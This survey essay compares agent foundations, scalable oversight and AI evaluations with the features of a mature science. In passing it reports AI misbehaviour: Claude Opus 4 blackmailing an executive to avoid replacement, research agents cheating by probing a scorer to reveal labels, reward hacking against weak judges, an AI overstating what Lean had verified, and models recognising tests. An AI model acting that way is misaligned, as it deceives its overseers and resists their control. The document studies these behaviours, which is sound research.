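Wentworth and Lorell also use a looser definition, which requires only that someone who has seen one observation learns nothing more about the latent from the other, even if neither reveals it exactly. They conjectured that wherever a latent approximately meets the looser definition, another approximately meets the stricter one, whose error is larger by at most a constant factor. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof, and that August they announced their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃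 Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They expected the result to be a foundation for nearly all their later work on the subject.

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had been about to try for the bounty, but decided instead to work through the published proof and improve its constant, as they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). After about 20 hours they found a step that didn't hold. With Lorell's help they strengthened their counterexamples and showed that the error this step introduced could be unlimited. Wentworth and Lorell added a note to their post saying the proof was invalid.

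Harwood and Gillen then tried to prove the conjecture themselves and failed. In their numerical searches, the error under the stricter definition was never more than about 1.82 times the error under the looser one, so they still thought the conjecture was true. They suggested that an automated theorem prover might prove it within a year or two.

### Agent foundations and the six features

1. An agreed object and vocabulary: no. The main terms are what researchers are trying to define, and rivals have no existing network that they can examine together.
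2. Exemplars: a few. Logical induction adapts an old argument that a bookmaker can win for certain against anyone whose beliefs break the laws of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues kept the argument but allowed only efficient bookmakers, much as Huygens adapted Galileo's pendulum. Others now extend their work in turn. *What comes with cheap math?*, an essay from 2026, describes a project that represents people and AI systems as logical inductors and asks when one can justifiably trust the other.
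3. Shared methods and tools: partly. Everyone uses proof and existing mathematics such as probability theory. But each programme also has its own apparatus, and knowing how to construct a trader is little help with the diagrams that Wentworth and Lorell use in their proofs.
4. Puzzles expected to have answers: yes, once researchers have chosen a definition. Harwood and Gillen's problem was short, precise and open to anyone. "What is an agent?" may have no single answer.
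5. Agreed standards for judging a result: yes for whether a theorem is true, no for whether it matters. The first standard is arguably stricter than any in interpretability, because one invalid step is enough to sink a proof. But a valid proof doesn't settle the value of its subject. One reviewer who had studied Wentworth's work admired his intuitions and still found his technical ideas oversold.
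6. Errors that other groups find and correct: yes, though few people do the checking. Harwood and Gillen needed no special equipment or access, and Wentworth and Lorell accepted the correction.

Agent foundations therefore has some of the features that people associate with a mature science. Its strongest is agreement about whether a result is correct, which is where interpretability is weakest, because interpretability researchers can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether an explanation is correct. In agent foundations, researchers can still disagree about whether a correct theorem concerns agents.

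Mathematics can expose some bad definitions by showing that a set of demands is inconsistent, as it did with the 17, or that a definition excludes a case somebody wanted to include. But it can't show that a consistent definition with elegant consequences fails to capture the intended concept.

### How a field gets a paradigm

Wentworth tells newcomers to alignment to expect to spend a lot of effort explaining their own frames (ways of looking at a problem), tools and strategy, because the field has no shared frames. He thinks such discussion spreads ideas and eventually creates a paradigm.

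Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thinks this is a mistake. He argues that a paradigm wins when someone uses it to do work that impresses even people with other approaches, not when researchers with different frames talk until they all agree on an average of them. He advises asking researchers from rival schools which problems they consider important, then solving one of those problems with one's own approach.

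Kuhn's text mostly supports Kwa. Kuhn wrote that paradigms gain their status because "they are more successful than their competitors in solving ..." that the practitioners regard as acute. Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar is an example. Kuhn observed that writers in early schools keep having to explain their foundations, as Wentworth recommends, but he described this as a result of having no paradigm, not as a way to get one.

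The book is less helpful to Kwa where Kuhn writes that supporters of rival paradigms often disagree about which problems a paradigm has to solve. In that case an impressive solution persuades only the people who wanted the problem solved. This probably happened with logical induction. It made progress on a problem that philosophers and statisticians had recognised for decades, but it didn't unite alignment researchers, many of whom had never thought of uncertainty about mathematics as one of their urgent problems.

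A reply in Wentworth's defence similarly argues that Newton could combine Kepler's laws with Galileo's ideas about force only because both men had explained themselves clearly. It adds that Wentworth also works on concrete problems, so his disagreement with Kwa is partly about emphasis.

The most encouraging precedent for agent foundations is the work in the 1930s on what it means for a problem to be solvable by a mechanical procedure. Mathematicians proposed several definitions that looked very different but turned out to be equivalent, and nearly everyone accepted them. Definitions of "agent" have not converged in this way. The precedent comes from a comment on *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, a short essay about how to judge alignment research. The commenter says that shared problems usually establish paradigms, because a group can agree that something doesn't work much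 more easily than it can agree on its nature. Sometimes the shared problem is that everyone is confused, as in the 1930s, but the commenter thinks such cases are uncommon.

### The case for not demanding normal science yet

Defenders of agent foundations say that asking for normal science too early leads researchers to work on the wrong questions. Those who must produce regular, checkable results will put off basic questions, such as what values are, even if alignment depends on them.

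"Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?" proposes instead to judge a line of research by whether it is likely to lead to better paradigms. Its author recalls asking Wentworth whether his work on natural concepts was a good paradigm. Wentworth said no, but that it would probably lead to one closer to what alignment needs, and guessed that the right paradigm was "maybe 3" paradigms away. By that standard he was unimpressed with AI control, research on getting useful work safely out of AI systems that may be misaligned, because he thought it was tractable but wouldn't lead to anything better.

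Another defender compares alignment to reaching the Moon from ancient Greece. Experiments on current models are like drawing the Moon more carefully, and some interpretability is like learning to grind stone, which might eventually lead to lenses. Agent foundations is like mathematics done out of curiosity, which leads to the calculus that rocket engineers need but takes a very long time.

Kuhn gives this case some support, since he thought the first scientists to adopt a new paradigm have to rely more on its promise than its record. But an unproductive line of research can look promising for years, and researchers can tell only afterwards whether a line led to a better paradigm. The comparison with the Moon also implies a serious disadvantage if powerful AI arrives soon.

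Critics worry that agent foundations may never have a track record to judge. One compares it to string theory, arguing that both fields chose subjects that experiments can't reach, very high energies for string theory and idealised superintelligence for agent foundations. A researcher in the field replied that he wants a general theory of agency that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and the critic asked for examples of such predictions.

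### Testing mathematical theories on trained networks

A few groups have tried to supply such predictions, mostly with theories of prediction and learning.

Computational mechanics, which began in physics, studies what a system must remember about the past to predict the future. For example, a machine might switch between three hidden states and print a letter each time. An ideal predictor keeps a probability for each state and updates all three after every letter. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, they can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For some machines, the points the predictor can reach form a fractal.

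In 2024 Adam Shai and his colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the letters from such a machine. They found that a linear map turned the network's activations into the points of the fractal. The theory had predicted this pattern in detail, and the experiment could have refuted it. But the researchers had chosen the hidden machine themselves, and nobody knows the corresponding machine for ordinary text. As with any probe, finding the pattern in the activations doesn't prove that the network uses it.

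Singular learning theory is about the shape of a network's error around its best weights. Take two networks with a single weight *w*, one with an error of *w*² and the other with an error of *w*⁴. Both do best at *w* = 0. If an error of up to 0.0001 is acceptable, the first weight has to lie between −0.01 and 0.01, while the second can lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. In simple cases like these, the proportion of weights with an error below ε shrinks in line with

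ε^λ

where λ, the learning coefficient, is 1/2 for the first network and 1/4 for the second. A lower λ means that the solution needs less precision. The theory predicts that, when two solutions fit the data equally well, an ideal statistical learner will come to favour the one with the lower λ. Engineers train networks by a different procedure, so researchers have to test how far the prediction carries over. One way is to estimate λ repeatedly during training and look for changes that coincide with a new stage of learning.

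Timaeus, the group that pioneered the use of singular learning theory in alignment, has joined with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to found a nonprofit called Resolution. Its founders hope the theory will show when to intervene in training, but they don't expect it to show what behaviour to aim for. They want to combine it with other theories, including agent foundations, and to use experiments to catch theoretical mistakes. They also say no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how companies build the most advanced models.

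Some mathematicians think useful theory usually develops through this kind of contact with real systems. One of them, discussing a related research programme, pointed out that physicists first noticed that quite different materials behaved alike, and only then worked out the deep mathematics behind it. If they had started with a theory of every possible magnet, they would probably have got nowhere.

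Neither theory yet provides a test for definitions of "goal" or "agent". Experiments on a trained network can refute a claim about how it represents its predictions, because researchers know what an ideal predictor would believe. To test a definition of "goal" in the same way, they would need a network whose goals they already agreed on.

### What cheap proofs change

In March 2026 a contributor to *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* described AI as good at simple experiments but otherwise mostly a better search engine. But in August OpenAI published solutions to ten mathematical problems on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade. According to *1st August 2026* (Willison, 2026), each solution cost less than $2,000, although OpenAI didn't say how much it had spent on problems it failed to solve. The solutions came with versions in Lean, a language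 that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

The same month, Lorell announced a Lean proof of the conjecture about natural latents, after about a month of work with language models. It showed that the error under the stricter definition is at most 1,771 times the error under the looser one. Other people, also using AI, reduced this factor to 698, 517, 96 and then less than 7. Someone also found a case in which the error was slightly more than double, so the earlier numerical searches had missed the worst cases. When one participant wanted a stronger version of the theorem, Claude Opus 5 produced a simple counterexample.

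This is very fast puzzle-solving. Several people worked on one agreed problem, built on each other's results and checked them by computer. AI has made it much easier to work out what follows from a definition, so researchers can sooner discard definitions that have unacceptable consequences.

Lean checks only the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the one its writer meant. In this case another researcher had already written the conjecture in Lean without AI, and confirmed that the new proof covered that version too. "What comes with cheap math?" reports more trouble in a project on trust between logical inductors, which relied heavily on Claude Opus 4.8. The project's checks had several times found large gaps between what the AI claimed in English and what Lean had verified. "What comes with cheap math?" could not say with confidence that the work had gone faster than it would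 have without AI.

A correct proof may also explain very little. Lorell thought his first proof was unfit for human readers, so he didn't publish it in ordinary mathematical prose. He hoped that a proof with a smaller constant would also be simpler. One reader wondered whether the difficulty meant that a useful theory was missing or that the conjecture was unnatural to begin with.

A year earlier, Wentworth and Lorell had expected the result to support nearly all their later work. Someone who helped extend it in 2026 said it was a fun challenge but not particularly important to the wider programme. The proof doesn't show who is right. "What comes with cheap math?" notes that Lean can't distinguish a good model from a bad one, and that an elaborate mathematical model is now much weaker evidence than it used to be that its author thought hard about the subject. Resolution's founders suspect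 that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and they say AI is still clearly worse than the best human researchers at judging which theorems are worth proving.

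## Scalable oversight: measuring whether weak judges can supervise strong models

Scalable oversight is meant for AI systems whose work nobody can check, which makes it hard to test. When researchers try a new way of supervising such a system, they can't tell whether its answers are right, so they can't tell whether the supervision worked. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counts this among the field's fundamental difficulties. Researchers therefore use substitute tasks where the supervisor can't check the work but someone else can.

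### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed "sandwiching" in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Researchers choose a task where a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another. For example, GPT-3 had absorbed a lot of medical knowledge but tended to answer health questions like a random internet user. People without medical training could try to get good advice from it without consulting doctors or medical books. Doctors would then judge how well they had done.

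*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports on a simplified version that used multiple-choice questions. Some came from specialised exams, and others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to read. Participants could ask an AI assistant anything they liked.

| | Exam questions | Stories |
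|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, from earlier estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either did alone. But the study had only five people on each task, and one in each group scored so well without help (84% and 89%) that the researchers left both out. Someone who already knows more than the model can't stand in for a weak supervisor. The participants also learned the right answer after each question, while a real supervisor would have to decide whether a method was reliable enough to use without knowing the right answers.

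### Debate in theory

Bowman and colleagues treated conversation with a model as a baseline for more elaborate methods to beat. The best studied of these is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one won. Each system is trained only to win. Irving and colleagues hoped this would make both honest, because they assumed that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

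Their example is counting prime numbers. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice says there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and claims four from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob points out that the second figure is false. Alice splits that range into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob again objects to the second figure. After two more splits, Alice has to defend a single number, such as 15. The judge only has to check that 15 is 3 × 5. If the range went up to a trillion, the debate would take about 40 splits and the judge would still check one number.

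Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to generalise the example. A judge working alone can answer only questions that are quick to solve. With one AI system supplying evidence, the judge can also answer questions whose solutions are quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the judge can answer any question in PSPACE, a much larger class. PSPACE contains the questions a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes.

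The theorem assumes a judge who never makes a mistake and debaters who always find the best move, and Irving and colleagues presented it as an analogy for human debates. One weakness of the original version is that an honest debater might need an impossibly long computation to make its case. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which a manageable computation is enough, even against a dishonest opponent with far more computing power.

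A dishonest debater can also build an argument so long and complicated that the opponent has no short rebuttal. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem, and a protocol from 2025 tries to reduce it. Theorists showed in 2026 that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and suggested using juries of varied judges.

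### Debate in experiments

The first experiments gave conflicting results. In 2022, debates did not help people answer questions about stories, but in a 2023 experiment they did. The judges in the 2023 experiment could not see the story at all, could ask questions, and could continue the debate until they were ready to decide. Debates between copies of GPT-4 still didn't help.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got debates between AI models to work. Two copies of a model argued for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story that the judge hadn't read. Each debate had three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument, and the debaters could quote the story. A program marked which quotations were genuine.

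| Judge's help | AI judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser, assigned the right answer half the time | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Researchers call the single-adviser version "consultancy". Khan and colleagues also had another model select the arguments it found most persuasive. Greater persuasiveness made the judge more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy. This is some evidence that training systems to win debates would favour the truth, but the debaters differed from the judge only in having read the story, and the judge could trust the quotations.

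In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks. They used nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. It usually also beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters had read a text that the judge couldn't see, but it had little or no advantage over the judge alone when nothing was hidden. Debate may therefore have helped Khan and colleagues' judges mainly by finding relevant passages for them.

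Consultancy is also a weak baseline to beat, because the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. In a fairer version, the adviser chose which answer to defend, and the judge was about equally likely to believe the adviser whether that answer was right or wrong. Debate made the judge much better at noticing when the model had chosen wrongly, but it also led the judge to reject some right answers.

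*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate by having one model solve programming and logic problems and another criticise its solutions, with nothing hidden from the judge. Debate helped in three of five combinations of models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critic. The first criticism produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a rule.

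*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with people. People made 507 judgements about little-known scientific and technological developments, with two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as the debaters. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not help. The improvement is real, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. This difference between people and AI judges is awkward for the field because many experiments use AI judges in place of people.

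### Training with debate

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers only prompted models to debate. The original proposal was to train them on the judge's decisions, which rewards them for finding the judge's weaknesses.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its answers. Without a critic, the judge's ratings kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, because the model was reward hacking, or learning to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. When they trained the same model to act as a critic too, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up.

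The critic had to keep its comments to 150 words at most. In early runs without a limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer ones. In a similar experiment that another group ran around the same time, the critic did learn to fool the judge with spurious objections. One difference is that the other group's model could already solve most of its problems before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why that group weakened its model by limiting how long it could reason.

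### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Debate is meant to give the supervisor better information. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) studies what happens if the supervision stays poor. A strong model trained on a weak supervisor's answers might learn to copy the mistakes. But if it can already do the task well, flawed examples could be enough to show it what the supervisor wants.

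The OpenAI team tested this in three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it answer new questions. Its answers, including the wrong ones, are the weak labels.
2. Train a large model on the weak labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it can do. This is the strong ceiling.

The result is a score called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

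PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, and the large model is right 75% of the time when trained on the small model's labels and 90% when trained on correct answers. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 0.5. A PGR of 0 would mean the large model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 would mean it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

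On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level model. It recovered nearly 80% when the team also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the supervisor's labels. But when models had to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer, a task much closer to how companies train their products, they recovered only about 10% of the gap. Large models trained for too long on the weak labels also began to pick up the supervisor's errors.

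Others have since worked out some of the mathematics. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the strong model outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

Debate researchers have adopted the same score. In the mathematics experiment, accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the model was trained on the correct answers. The critic recovered 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap, a PGR of about 0.45. This figure isn't directly comparable with those of Burns and colleagues, because its lower reference point is the model trained without a critic, while theirs is the weak supervisor itself.

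### AI agents that do the research

Researchers can hand this work to AI because a single score measures progress. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave the chatbot-preference problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, with two small open models as teacher and student. Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

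The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could practice on the test itself. Some cheated, for example by changing a single answer to see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. On programming problems, agents ignored the weak teacher and ran the code to see whether it worked. The researchers had not predicted these tricks.

The best method also worked on mathematics and programming questions that the agents had not used to develop it. Another good method worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The agents found good solutions to the small problem, but there is little evidence yet that they help with large models.

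Wen and colleagues conclude that designing good tests is becoming the bottleneck. Many alignment problems have no score that agents can try to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) suggests giving agents the notes and code from a completed research project and comparing their continuation with what people did.

### Scalable oversight and the six features

1. An agreed object and vocabulary: partly. Researchers agree on the general problem, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) can define the field in a sentence and list its main methods. They don't share an object like GPT-2 small. What they study is a gap between supervisor and model, which may be in information, reading time or general ability, and a method that works for one gap may fail for another.
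2. Exemplars: yes. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues based their prompts on those of Khan and colleagues and extended the design to new tasks. Wen and colleagues did the same with the weak-to-strong experiment.
3. Shared methods and tools: yes. Consultancy is the usual comparison for debate, several groups use the same set of stories, and PGR has spread from one line of research to another.
4. Puzzles expected to have answers: yes for the experiments. It may be impossible for people to supervise a system far more capable than they are, whatever the method.
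5. Agreed standards for judging a result: yes within an experiment, because the researchers know the right answers. They disagree about what the result implies for systems that nobody can check.
6. Errors that other groups find and correct: yes. Within a few months, a second group had shown that the advantage of debate over answering alone depended largely on hiding the story. Groups in several countries and at different kinds of institution have since tested when debate helps.

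Scalable oversight has most of these features, and its standards are clearer than interpretability's. Nearly every oversight experiment includes ground truth from the start, whereas interpretability researchers have to build special networks to get it. Exemplars, a common score and known answers therefore can't distinguish interpretability from other alignment research.

### Whether the stand-ins are good enough

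Cotra expected that if a method had already worked for supervisors at several levels of ability and in several subjects, it would probably keep working on models slightly better than the best experts. This argument is reasonable for small steps in ability but weaker for large ones. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which four kinds of oversight, including debate, all succeeded less often as the supervised model grew stronger.

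Burns and colleagues identified two reasons their experiment may be too easy. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human errors more easily than today's large models copy small models' errors. Today's models were also trained on a lot of text by people who perform the experiment's tasks well, and no such text will exist for tasks beyond human ability.

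The debate experiments have a similar problem because companies train their models to be honest, which may make them unusually bad at defending wrong answers. A system trying to deceive its judge might defend them much better. Cotra conceded that her proposal wasn't designed for a system that behaves well only until it is strong enough to misbehave, though she thought researchers might learn from milder cases.

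A reader of Cotra's essay pointed out that people have faced the sandwich problem for centuries. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows how to write one. Together they usually produce a worse contract than an owner who also knew the law would. If people haven't solved this problem among themselves, a few experiments with chatbots may not solve it.

### Expensive judges and short-lived results

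Human judges are slow and costly. Khan and colleagues needed more than a thousand hours of paid work, while a student can patch every attention head in GPT-2 small in a day. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used AI judges partly to save money, which let them run about five million model calls. But Carro and colleagues' results show that AI judges can respond to debate differently from people. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses complexity theory to analyze how much human judging a debate needs. Weak-to-strong experiments avoid the cost by using no people, so they provide less evidence about human supervisors.

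Results also go out of date quickly. Debates between AI models failed in a study from November 2023 and succeeded in one from February 2024, which used a newer model and a better set-up. Sandwiching no longer applies once the model overtakes the experts, and Elasky and colleagues found that most of the tests they considered were either too easy for current models or had unreliable answers. Oversight researchers have to keep finding new tasks and new pairs of models, which makes it harder to build on old results than in interpretability, where researchers can go back to the same circuit in GPT-2 for years.

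### The same objection applies to toy models

Defenders of scalable oversight can reply that interpretability's toy models are stand-ins too. Nobody knows how far an explanation of modular addition carries over to a large language model, and sparse autoencoders worked less well in practice than simple tests had suggested. Anyone who dismisses a debate about a story hidden from the judge as unrealistic should have similar doubts about a network with five invented features.

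The reply is fair, but interpretability researchers can at least take a method from a toy model to a current language model and test its predictions there. Oversight researchers can't yet do this with the systems that worry them most. As models overtake experts, experiments will come closer to the real problem, but fewer people will be able to supply the right answers. Mathematics and programming are partial exceptions because a computer can often check the result, but that also puts them among the tasks that least need this kind of supervision.

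## Evaluations: measuring what models do

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as breaking into a poorly secured server when asked. A propensity evaluation measures what it tends to do unasked, such as breaking into the server because that is the quickest way to finish another task.

A single success is good evidence of a capability, but a failure may only mean that the evaluator wrote poor instructions or gave the model the wrong tools. Propensities are harder to measure, because the rate of misbehaviour depends on which situations the evaluator chooses. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave models control of a fictional company's email. After reading that the company was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left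 it few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure is a poor guide to how often the model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), from the AI-testing nonprofit METR, introduced the best-known capability measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model succeeds at in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model usually works several times faster.

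1. Collect tasks. METR has about 230, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from one second to more than 20 hours of human work, and a program can check the answers.
2. Time people on them. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as √(1 × 4), or two hours.
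3. Run the model on every task several times and record how often it succeeds.
4. Fit a curve to the results.
5. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time and *h* is the 50% horizon. METR fits *h* and β to each model's results. If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. If β were 0.5, success would fall more gradually as tasks got longer, and the model would reach 80% only on tasks of 7.5 minutes or less.

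A model with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length can still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

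Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Their design soon became an exemplar. METR has used it to compare horizons in other subjects, and other researchers have tried to explain the shape of the curve. Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a model might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. Its success rate would then halve each time the task grew by the length of the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon would always be about 32% of the 50% horizon. One later model seems to violate this precise prediction. METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour, while Ord's rule would give an 80% horizon of almost four hours.

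### Problems at long horizons

The 12-hour figure is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

One reason is that METR has few long tasks and none over 30 hours. *How to game the METR plot* similarly objected that the tasks that mattered most in 2025 numbered only 14, so one or two more successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Most of the tasks are secret, but 34 are public. METR's more recent *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that excluding the public tasks reduces the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model did so well on a few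 public tasks in AI research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

The fitted curve can also give a model a shorter time horizon when its results improve. When METR altered the results so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length.

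Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. METR had no valid human timings for 29% of its tasks and used experts' estimates for those. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

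The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), LessWrong user ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the human times. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Changing the tasks affected the trend more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks, which reduced the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, and those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%.

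METR extended its tests in November 2026, adding much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also says that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of these evaluations clearly useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these are closer to real research, but METR needs people to mark some of them, so other groups will find the results harder to reproduce.

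### The call for a science of evaluations

Early in 2024, Apollo Research's *We Need a Science of Evals* argued that evaluations were still exploratory research and should mature into rigorous standards. Apollo, which tests models for deception, compared evaluations with aircraft testing. Engineers know how a material responds to fatigue and temperature, so passengers have reason to trust a part that passes their tests. Evaluators knew much less about the models they tested. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) had found that trivial changes to a prompt's format, such as spacing and punctuation, could change one model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points.

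In the *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), researchers who had worked on AI evaluation longer than Apollo welcomed its appeal but warned against repeating existing work. Specialists in natural language processing had the same complaint about mechanistic interpretability.

Later work has concentrated on validity, meaning whether a test measures what its name suggests. Kuhn's instrument-maker also had to show that an instrument measured what it was meant to. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Many of the benchmarks were meant to measure something like "reasoning" or "safety" but lacked a clear definition of it, and only 16% came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty.

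Propensity tests have the greater problem, because "scheming" is much harder to define than a working program. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes and read too much into what the animals did. They saw similar problems in the AI research, including a lack of control conditions and no clear theory of what scheming is. They did not dismiss the risk, but wanted better experiments.

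An evaluation score measures how often a particular model succeeded at particular tasks with particular instructions and tools. Broader conclusions need further evidence. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. But when Epoch gave both models tasks from its own work, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, and neither model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

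Naam (2026) criticizes time horizons more broadly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. For the same models at 80% success, estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. Other people had extrapolated these estimates from Epoch's index, and METR had not measured them. The comparison is therefore better evidence against such extrapolations than against METR's measurements, though METR also warns that its tasks are much tidier than most jobs.

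### Tests that wear out

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, in March 2026. People could solve all of them, and the best models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, so the ranking depends on the software around the model.

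Evaluators call a test saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. They then have to write a harder test, whose scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. Saturation is partly a sign of success, since a test that no model ever passes is also useless. But it makes knowledge harder to accumulate, as in scalable oversight, because evaluators have to keep rebuilding their tests.

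### Models that recognise the test

Unlike water measured with a thermometer, a language model may recognize that it is being measured. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

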